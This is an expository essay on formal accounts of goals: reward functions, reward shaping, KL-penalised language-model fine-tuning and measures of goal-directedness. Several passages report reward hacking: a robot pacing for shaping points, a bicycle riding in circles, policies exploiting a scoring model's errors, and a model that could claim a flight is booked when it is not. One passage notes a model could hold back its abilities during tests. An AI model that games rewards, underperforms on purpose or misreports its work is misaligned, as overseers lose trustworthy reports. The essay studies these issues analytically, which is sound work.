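The strongest argument for utility theory over goal-models is that agents usually have to settle for something imperfect. Suppose the money runs out and the architect can build a cathedral without its spire or one without its stained glass. Aiming to get closer to the ideal doesn't help the architect choose without a way to tell which option is closer, or which loss is worse. Refusing to compromise is also a choice, and it leaves the cathedral unfinished. Similarly, treating all of the rocket's possible misses as equal is acceptable only while it can still hit its target. If it is going to miss, it matters a great deal whether it comes down in the sea or on a town.

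So an agent that can represent only its ideal will be helpless in most of the situations it meets. But the architect only needs to compare the options that actually come up, not assign a number to every possible building. Some of these comparisons can stay unresolved, as they did for the person with the egg and the album. An architect might be sure that losing the spire is worse than losing the glass, but have no view on whether a perfect chapel would be better than either.

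## Goals as rewards, and what rewards can express

A utility function can score a history after it ends. A robot that learns from experience needs feedback sooner, so engineers usually give it a numerical reward at each step and train it to collect a large total. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which Taha quotes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives.

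Most research on the hypothesis is about *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the agent's current state and what it does there. A point for being at the charger is a Markov reward, but a point for being at the charger after passing the window is one only if the robot's state includes a record of whether it has passed the window.

Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

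r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and reaching the charger earns 10 points, a robot that arrives on its third step gets 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, and one that arrives on its fifth gets 6.6. Discounting therefore gives the robot an incentive to arrive sooner.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. It is trivially true if the goal is to follow one particular policy because, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, we can give +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. The same reward scheme made the pacing robot a perfect utility maximiser. The hypothesis is harder to satisfy when the goal leaves the agent some choice.

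### Music in exactly one room

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), Alice has a task in mind and has to convey it to Bob, a learning agent, by choosing his rewards. She might specify the task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward then expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible total and every other policy earns less.

Their smallest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions. Suppose Bob is a robot that walks back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and either plays music or stays quiet in each. Alice wants music in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. Bob's state is just the room he is in, so Alice can set only four rewards: K and k for music and quiet in the kitchen, and H and h for music and quiet in the hall.

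| Bob's policy | Reward per round trip | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Music in the kitchen only | K + h | Yes |
| Music in the hall only | k + H | Yes |
| Music in both | K + H | No |
| Music in neither | k + h | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to K + k + H + h, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned 10 points, the two unacceptable ones would earn 20 between them, so at least one would earn 10 or more. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks the hall's rewards by the same factor in every row.

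Alice could try a looser standard that lets acceptable policies earn different amounts, as long as they all earn more than the unacceptable ones. She could then express "music in at least one room" by giving one point for each room with music, which makes the totals 2, 1, 1 and 0. She still couldn't express "music in exactly one room", because the two acceptable totals would have to be larger than the two unacceptable ones yet add up to the same sum.

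She can solve the problem by giving Bob a point whenever he does something different from what he did in the previous room. This is a Markov reward again if Bob's state includes what he did there. So the result limits what reward can express *given a description of the states*, and a goal may determine which description we need, as it did for Amir and colleagues' walk to the park.

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample is about places the agent never reaches. If Bob can't get into the hall, no reward can make him prefer a policy of being quiet there to one of playing music there, because both policies earn the same reward. The corridor robot's charger was always in cell 5 during training, so for the same reason we couldn't tell whether the reward-trained robot had learned to go to its charger or to cell 5.

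To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with a matching reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The original theorem is only that some environments have tasks that no reward can express. Abel and Ho summarise it as saying that every finite environment has such a task, which is too strong, because a reward can pick out any set of actions when there is only one state.

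Abel and colleagues prove that two environments can each have a reward that expresses a given task, even when no single reward expresses it in both. This counts against identifying the goal with the reward, since we would normally say that Alice wants the same thing in both environments.

### The condition about time

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define goals as preferences over histories rather than policies. They worry that if a goal were just a set of policies, an agent would have nothing to figure out and would only have to follow one of them.

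If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function can represent them, and we can reward the agent at each step with the change in the utility of its history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward can depend on the whole history up to that step, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any step t and two possible continuations, A and B. Putting t in front of both may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all continuations:

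u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Suppose reaching the charger is worth 10 and reaching the window is worth 6, and waiting for a lift has a reward of −1 and a factor of 0.9. If the agent has to wait first, the charger is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the window is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, so the difference between them shrinks from 4 to 3.6.

The axiom refers only to preferences, not utilities. When γ(t) is 1, it requires the robot to be indifferent between two coin tosses. In the first, the robot gets the charger after the wait on heads and the window at once on tails. In the second, it gets the charger at once on heads and the window after the wait on tails. Both tosses give the robot a 50% chance of having to wait, and they differ only in which place the wait delays.

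Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward with a discount for each kind of step represents them. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language.

Wanting coffee on the way to the park violates the fifth axiom. Say a walk is worth 1 if it stops at the café for coffee and then reaches the park, and 0 otherwise. Without the stop, arriving at the park and arriving at the library are both worth 0, so the difference between them is 0. After the stop, the park is worth 1 and the library 0, so the difference is 1, and no factor can scale 0 up to 1. But if the agent can see whether it is holding coffee, a reward of 1 for arriving at the park with coffee expresses the goal.

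The Mars rover's maintenance goal satisfies the axiom, but only because the discount can differ between steps. Suppose keeping the battery at 30 per cent or more throughout has a value of 0, and letting it fall below that has a value of −1, however often it happens. We give any step below 30 per cent a reward of −1 and a discount of 0, and every other step a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. The first lapse brings the total to −1, and its discount of 0 excludes all later rewards. With a constant discount of 1, a second lapse would lower the total to −2.

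Goals with limits on averages instead violate independence, one of the older axioms. Suppose the robot wants to earn as many points as possible while keeping its chance of a fall to at most 10 per cent. A safe plan earns 5 points, and a risky one earns 8 with a 15 per cent chance of a fall, so it chooses the safe plan. Now let a coin toss decide whether it follows its chosen plan or a second safe plan that also earns 5. Choosing the risky plan now gives an average of 6.5 points with only a 7.5 per cent chance of a fall, so the robot reverses its choice and takes the risky plan.

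*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the hypothesis also rules out goals that an agent can't compare or trade off against each other, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Even if such goals are irrational and an agent shouldn't have them, it still can, as when someone has ambitions for two careers but can't rank them.

Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where a designer has the preferences and sends rewards to a separate agent. The reward then expresses the designer's goal, which the agent may or may not come to share.

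### How a goal is written and what it means

Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence, which has both a form and a meaning. On their account, a reward function is one way to write down a goal, and its meaning is a preference over policies. A single reward value, such as 7, has no meaning by itself. Doubling every reward gives a different function with the same meaning, because it ranks policies in the same order.

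A rat example shows why we shouldn't identify the goal with the behaviour. In one situation, the rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one that is two metres to the left of the direct path to the big cheese. In another, it wants the big cheese and a small pink one that is two metres to the right of that path. If we average the two routes, the detours cancel out, and the rat walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. If we instead combine the goals before planning a route, the rat collects all three.

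Averaging is a crude way to combine behaviours. If the rat instead followed one route and then the other, it would get all the cheese but walk to the big piece twice. To find the short route, it has to plan again, starting from what it wants.

Abel and Ho list eleven ways of writing goals, comparing how easy each is to compute with and how much it can express relative to a Markov reward. Dynamic programming, the main computational method in the list, finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that could come next.

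| Goal language | What it specifies | Dynamic programming? | Compared with Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A discounted sum of step rewards | Yes | The same |
| Average reward | The long-run average per step | Yes | More |
| Risk-sensitive | Total reward, adjusted for how much it varies | Yes | More |
| Distributional | Probabilities of different totals | Yes | The same |
| Constrained | The most of one reward within limits on others | Yes | More |
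| Lexicographic | One reward first, others to break ties | No | More |
| Satisficing | Any result that is good enough | Unknown | More |
| Blackwell optimal | The best policy for all discounts near 1 | Yes | More |
| First-order logic | A condition on a state | Yes | The same |
| Temporal logic | A condition on a whole history | Yes | More |
| Reward programs | A program that scores behaviour | Varies | More |

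A target state belongs in the row for first-order logic, since "the robot is at the charger" is a condition that a state either meets or doesn't. A maintenance goal such as "the battery is always at 30 per cent or more" belongs under temporal logic. The distance to the target makes such a goal easier to plan for but adds nothing to its meaning.

A target distribution doesn't fit into any row. When an agent minimises the divergence between its forecast F and its target T, an outcome x contributes log(F(x)/T(x)), which depends on how likely the agent's own policy makes x. A reward assigns a history the same number regardless of what else might have happened. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simple example. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy, because if the mixture is best, always playing rock is just as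 good. A target of one third for each move makes the mixture the only best policy.

But rewards can also express some goals that target distributions can't. As we saw, an agent whose target gives failure some weight will gamble, so it can't copy an agent that always prefers a higher chance of success. The most similar goals in the table are the risk-sensitive and constrained ones, which also depend on the whole distribution of results.

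Some researchers would drop rewards altogether. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that maximising a reward makes an agent's plans impossible to interpret, and proposes planning instead with records of which goals and constraints an action would satisfy. A total of 12 points, for instance, doesn't show whether the robot reached its charger or collected several smaller rewards.

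### Paying an agent to close the gap

A robot that gets a reward only at its charger may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so a designer might also reward each step that brings it closer. Suppose the corridor has no door, the robot starts in cell 2 and the charger is in cell 5. Arriving earns 10 points and ends the run, which can last at most 40 steps. Each step towards the charger earns an extra point, and steps away carry no penalty.

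If the robot goes straight to the charger, it earns 3 + 10 = 13 points. But it can also step from cell 2 to cell 3 and back, earning a point for each round trip. It has time for 18 round trips before it walks to the charger, for a total of 13 + 18 = 31 points. That is the highest possible score, so a good learner will spend most of the run moving back and forth between the two cells.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes two researchers who trained a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that bonuses repeated at every step can make an agent put off finishing.

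Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. We give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. For the robot, let Φ be minus the number of cells to the charger, so it is −3 in cell 2, −2 in cell 3 and 0 at the charger. With γ = 0.9, moving from cell 2 to cell 3 adds 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 points, and moving back adds 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7.

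| Route | Original total | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the charger | 8.10 | 11.10 |
| One round trip first | 6.56 | 9.56 |
| Two round trips first | 5.31 | 8.31 |

Shaping adds 3 points to every route, so it doesn't change their ranking. Each cell's potential is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting cell's potential remains in the sum. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of extra reward, except one that just rescales the original rewards, can change the best policy in some environment.

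Abel and Ho describe shaping as rewriting a goal without changing its meaning. Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, aims each day to beat the previous day's time. If she enjoys improving but doesn't mind getting slower, her best plan is to repeatedly slow down so that she can improve again.

This is also a problem for the strong version of the gap definition, if it means that agents want to *reduce* gaps. Such an agent would have a reason to open new gaps so that it could reduce them. An agent that wants the gap to be closed has no such reason. The potential also removes the reason, because it subtracts reward for each step back.

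The potential doesn't have to be accurate to leave the best route unchanged. If a locked door blocks the charger and the key is in cell 1, counting cells draws the robot towards the door while it is learning, but the best route stays the same. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. If we instead use the true number of steps remaining, and each step also loses a point, the reward is −1 + 1 = 0 for every step on the best route and negative for every other step. But, as we saw, working out that number is about as hard as finding the route.

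*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that when runs have a limited length, the potential of every final state must be zero. Suppose, without discounting, that time runs out while one robot is in cell 4 and another is back in cell 2. With the usual potentials, the first would gain 2 points and the second none. Setting the final potential to zero gives both robots 3 points, so ending close to the goal earns no more than making no progress.

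For long tasks that agents rarely finish, engineers may want to reward near misses. *Tev* (2026) describes a reward that gives up the guarantee by design and credits partial progress, while ensuring that any run that completes the task outscores any that doesn't. This changes the meaning of the goal, because the new reward ranks failures that the original treated as equal.

### A target for a language model's outputs

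When engineers fine-tune a language model with reward, the policy π gives a probability to each response y, and a reward r(y) scores the response. Often another model, trained on people's judgements, supplies the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximised this score alone might exploit the scoring model's errors, so engineers typically subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. The policy then maximises

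E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the original model answers a question vaguely 90 per cent of the time, for a reward of 0, and clearly 10 per cent of the time, for a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the vague answer keeps its weight of 0.9, and the clear answer's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 1.64, gives the clear answer a probability of 45 per cent. With β = 1 it would be 23 per cent, and with β = 0.1 it would be more than 99.9 per cent.

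To see why this is the best policy, we can solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, π₀ cancels out and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. In the example, the best policy scores 0.25 and the original model, which incurs no penalty, scores 0.1. A policy that gives only clear answers scores −0.15, because the penalty outweighs the reward.

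*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that this optimum is unique and notes that researchers in several fields had found the same formula independently. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as prior beliefs and the reward as evidence that updates them. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the result for whole rollouts, which are records of everything a model does while attempting a task.

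So fine-tuning with a penalty fits the formula for the gap as a divergence, with the model's outputs as the forecast and π* as the target. It also favours randomness, as that formula does. With β = 0.5, a policy that answers vaguely 55 per cent of the time beats one that always answers clearly. The randomness is useful here because, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and the penalty works against this.

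But real training may not get close to π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, β starts at 0.005, drops to 0.001 after 40 steps and reaches zero after 80. This schedule gave slightly better accuracy than training without a penalty. But even at 0.005, the formula multiplies the odds of a response by e²⁰⁰ for each extra point of reward, so π* puts practically all its weight on the best-scoring responses.

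For a model that answers questions, π* is a distribution over texts, so we also can't conclude from it that the model wants the world to be as those texts describe. If the score depends only on the message, "your flight is booked" can have a high weight in π* whether or not there is a booking. An agent's rollouts may include more of the world, such as the airline's reply, but π* still covers only what appears in them.

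A target is supposed to represent what the agent wants, but π* mixes that with how likely the original model was to give each response. In our example, the vague answer has a higher probability than the clear one, despite its lower reward, because the original model gave it so often. We can't tell from π* alone whether a response has a high probability because it scored well or because it was already common.

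The model also doesn't need to contain π*. Computing Z exactly would require summing a term for every possible response, which nobody does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a process in which the model samples some responses and receives scores and penalties for them, and the training program then adjusts the model. The training program closes the gap, and the trained model can simply produce responses with roughly the right probabilities.

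The tests for rats make the difference clear. If engineers reward brief answers instead of clear ones, π* changes at once, but the model's answers stay the same until they retrain it. Turning a thermostat's dial immediately changes what the heater does, because the dial is part of the thermostat.

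## Attributing goals from behaviour alone

A trained model may have no separate part that engineers can read as its target, but they can still watch what it does. People often guess one another's goals from behaviour, and one view in philosophy is that having a goal consists only of behaving in the right way.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways a chess player could predict a computer's next move. If the player knew the physical state of every part, they could in principle work out the move from the laws of nature, which Dennett calls the physical stance. If they knew the program, they could follow its instructions, which is the design stance. The best chess programs of 1971 were too complicated for either method in practice. But the player can take the intentional stance and assume that the computer will make the most rational move, given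 its goals and the information it has. We use this stance on animals too. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having read any maze experiments.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives a method for attributing beliefs and desires. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and desires in the full sense, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). The gap definition requires a world model and a target inside the agent, whereas Dennett requires only successful prediction.

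By this standard, even very simple things can have goals. Dennett applies the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter condition, that a desire should unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. Probably no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else, but saying that the animal wants food unites them. Mentioning a desire adds little for a thermostat, because it closes its switch by the same mechanism every time.

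### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In its main example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Here, the measure is of how well the goal of getting cheese predicts the mouse's behaviour.

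We first write the goal as a utility function, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Then we need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. A clumsy mouse can want cheese as much as a skilful one, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success a mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. These policies have the form

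P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how reliably the mouse acts on the goal. At β = 0 it picks a side at random, and at large values it nearly always goes to the cheese.

Next we choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. This is log 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the average for random guessing:

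(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

We can also read the score as evidence. If the mouse makes ten such choices and goes to the cheese eight times, the cheese hypothesis makes that sequence 0.8⁸ × 0.2² / 0.5¹⁰ = 6.9 times as probable as random movement does. This ratio equals e raised to ten times the score.

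Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and note that we could give such scores a minus sign.

If we don't know what the mouse wants, we can try every utility function over some set of variables and take the highest score. If those variables include the mouse's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they don't think scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us much.

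They tested the measure on a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it a square too far upwards. They widened the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any goal over positions |
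|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

These scores are much higher than the mouse's because the agent makes many choices. The middle column mostly falls as the goal widens, because more policies do well at a wide goal and reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behaviour better. In the first row, the search should have found a score of at least 37.8, since the actual reward was among the goals it could have chosen. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search may miss the best goal, so it gives only a lower bound.

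In another experiment, the agent acted at random on a tenth of its steps. Its score for the actual reward was only 2.4, although the search found another goal with a score of 26.1. This is probably because the policies in the formula rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas a random step is as likely to go off a cliff as anywhere else. The score therefore depends on what kind of mistakes we expect from an agent with a goal.

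Two later studies of language models pursue the same aim with a different method. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may lack an ability rather than a goal. It first tests the agent's abilities, then alters its surroundings and gives it tasks with several goals. It also looks for evidence in the agent's internals. The other study, which Tom Everitt led after working on the mouse measure, includes ability in the formula itself.

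### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their argument consists of variations on the mouse example.

In the first case, there is no cheese. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But the formula gives a score of 0 when nothing the mouse does affects its utility, because the only policy in the comparison is the random one. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. All behaviours do score equally, but a score of 0 means that the goal doesn't help us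 predict any of them.

The missing cheese reveals a different problem. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese surely has a goal, even if someone ate the cheese an hour ago, but it also scores 0. This is because the measure compares the mouse's moves with what would work in the real grid rather than in the mouse's world model. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole raises the same problem.

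The second variation replaces the mouse with a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the measure may already handle this case, since a stone can't affect whether it gets cheese. But this depends on which options we list. If we describe the stone as choosing between left, right and staying put, it always "chooses" to stay, and it gets the maximum score of log 3, or 1.10, for the goal of being where it is. To avoid this, we have to decide beforehand that a stone has no options, because the formula doesn't determine which options something has.

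The third example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer depends on how we formalise the example, because the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. The score is 0 under either description if the utilities are the same, because all policies are then equally successful. Their point is stronger if the search also considers utilities for the route. A mouse that always falls in from the left would then get the maximum score for preferring the left-hand route.

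Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, perhaps even cream cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or just to have it. Two goals that imply the same moves in every situation we have scored get the same score. Similarly, in the grid with the wide goal, the reward was the same for all four squares, but a goal that included only the nearer ones predicted the agent better. We could block the nearer squares to see whether the agent went to the others, and we could offer the mouse cream cheese, but each test would settle only one of many such questions.

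Some of these questions may have no answer, though. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" Language often makes us state a desire more precisely than we had it, but a mouse never has to state its desires. If nothing about the mouse settles whether it wants cheddar or cheese in general, equal scores for the two goals aren't a flaw in the measure.

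The last variation has two mice, each of which can see the other's decision while making its own. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the formula doesn't allow. We can remove the loop by letting each mouse see only the other's previous move. We can also hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings, but the score then describes only how the first mouse behaves with this particular rival. If the second mouse sees the first walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which requires a theory of the first mouse's goals and beliefs. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

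They conclude that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right, but that doesn't make the score a matter of taste. Once we have chosen the options, the variables and the possible goals, whether a goal predicts the mouse better than chance is a fact about the mouse. Dennett similarly held that belief is objective even though we can detect it only by taking the intentional stance. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he argues that human affairs contain patterns that survive many random disturbances. Someone who predicted people's behaviour from physics alone would miss these patterns, and would be amazed when an ordinary prediction about what a person would do came true.

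### Trying less hard than one can

A beginner who plays chess as well as they can is trying harder than a grandmaster who plays carelessly, even if the grandmaster wins. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness so that the beginner can score higher. It is how fully an agent uses its abilities towards a goal someone has given it:

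goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each one any number of times. The readings have a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, so one reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and the average of four readings by 0.4.

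To find out how well a model could do, Everitt and colleagues separately had it estimate the height of a single block. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding errors like the model's to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could average 17 centimetres according to the simulations, but actually averages 16.5. It gains 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so it scores 0.75. Another model might measure less accurately and be able to average only 16. If it does average 16, it scores 1, despite building shorter towers.

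Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. One task was to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random. A final task combined all of this with measuring.

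No model was fully goal-directed when it had to measure the blocks as part of a larger task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger tasks than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it started building anyway and ended up with a worse tower than it could have built.

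The scores differed from task performance. GPT-4o and an older version of GPT-4 were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers. They got low scores because they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose which towers to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

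Conversation length doesn't explain most of the shortfall, even if language models get worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same steps themselves.

The formula assumes that a model uses its full abilities in the separate tests. A model that held back equally in the tests and in the larger task would score 1, because the tests would underestimate its abilities. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness, which is plausible but can't be exactly true of every model. They also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may have trained it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing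 another goal quite effectively. The low scores therefore show that the models had abilities they didn't use, but not why.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking ability into account could also deal with the stone. It isn't clear how, since a stone's actual, best possible and random results are all the same, so the formula gives 0/0.

### One walk, many explanations

The measures so far score how well a goal explains behaviour, given the facts about the surroundings. However, an agent acts on what it believes. The corridor robot's walk to cell 5 fitted several combinations of belief and goal. But if we score the walk only against the charger's true position, it counts as evidence that the robot is avoiding the charger.

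Dennett recognised that we have to attribute beliefs and desires together. When someone doesn't do what we predicted, we usually first revise the beliefs ("he must not have heard") or goals we attributed to them, and only then doubt that they are rational. With enough revisions, we could explain almost any behaviour.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) jointly attribute to a system an environment it supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. They allow this attribution if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The real environment doesn't matter, so the system can be badly mistaken about where it is.

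Many packages usually fit the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues also prove that for any behaviour without randomness, some package makes that behaviour the *only* best one. We can always construct such a package by supposing the system believes that doing anything else would end all hope of success. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs. Partly random behaviour can never be the only best one, because it is a mixture of fixed behaviours that would do just as well.

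This is the triviality objection with a belief in place of a peculiar utility function. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief is rarely a useful explanation, but their theory doesn't yet include a criterion for judging one package better than another. They think this criterion may involve the limits on an agent's memory and computing power.

They also show that we can't always work out an agent's beliefs first and its goal afterwards. Suppose a robot takes a step that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but it can't tell whether the step worked. Pressing button A will now bring a second success if the step worked, and pressing button B will bring a first success if it failed. The robot needs only one success, so its choice matters only if the step failed, and it should therefore press B.

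Someone watching the agent press B could conclude either that it is certain the first step failed, or that it thinks the step probably worked but has no use for a second success. Both explanations fit everything it does from then on. McGregor and colleagues prove that an explanation of the first kind is always available. We can update the beliefs we attribute to an agent as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded, even when it hasn't learned this.

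### What a record of past choices leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that we often can't predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even if we know what it wants, that it is rational, and that its world model is accurate wherever we have watched it. They also calculate how much uncertainty remains.

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and it has learned exactly how well each works for its present patients. Out of every 100 patients on A, 40 have healthy blood pressure, and all 40 do well. Out of every 100 on B, 40 also have healthy blood pressure, but only 20 of them do well. The AI will now treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will it prefer?

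The record covers only the 40 patients who had healthy blood pressure without the drug. It contains nothing about how the other 60 would do if the drug changed theirs, so the AI could believe anything about them. In the worst case for A, the AI believes that none of the 60 would do well on A and all of them would on B. It then expects 40 patients in 100 to do well on A and 80 on B. In the best case for A, it expects 100 on A and 20 on B. The AI's preference for A over B, measured as the difference in the share of patients it expects to do well, is therefore somewhere between

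0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 and (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8.

This range includes zero, so we can't rule out either treatment. The bounds are also exact. For the lower one, Bellot and colleagues construct a world model that matches the whole record and in which B is better by 0.4.

The record would be more useful if the new situation had been common in it. If 80 of 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure, and all 80 did well on A and 40 did well on B, then A would be ahead by 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2 even in the worst case, so we would know the AI will choose A. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of behaviour can rule out any choice if we know only that something about patients' blood pressure will change.

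All of this assumes that we know the AI's goal, but the AI may have learned to aim at something that only resembles the patients' health. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who do well by our standard also do well by the AI's, the worst case for A in the original example falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two standards are related, it falls to −1, and the record is no help.

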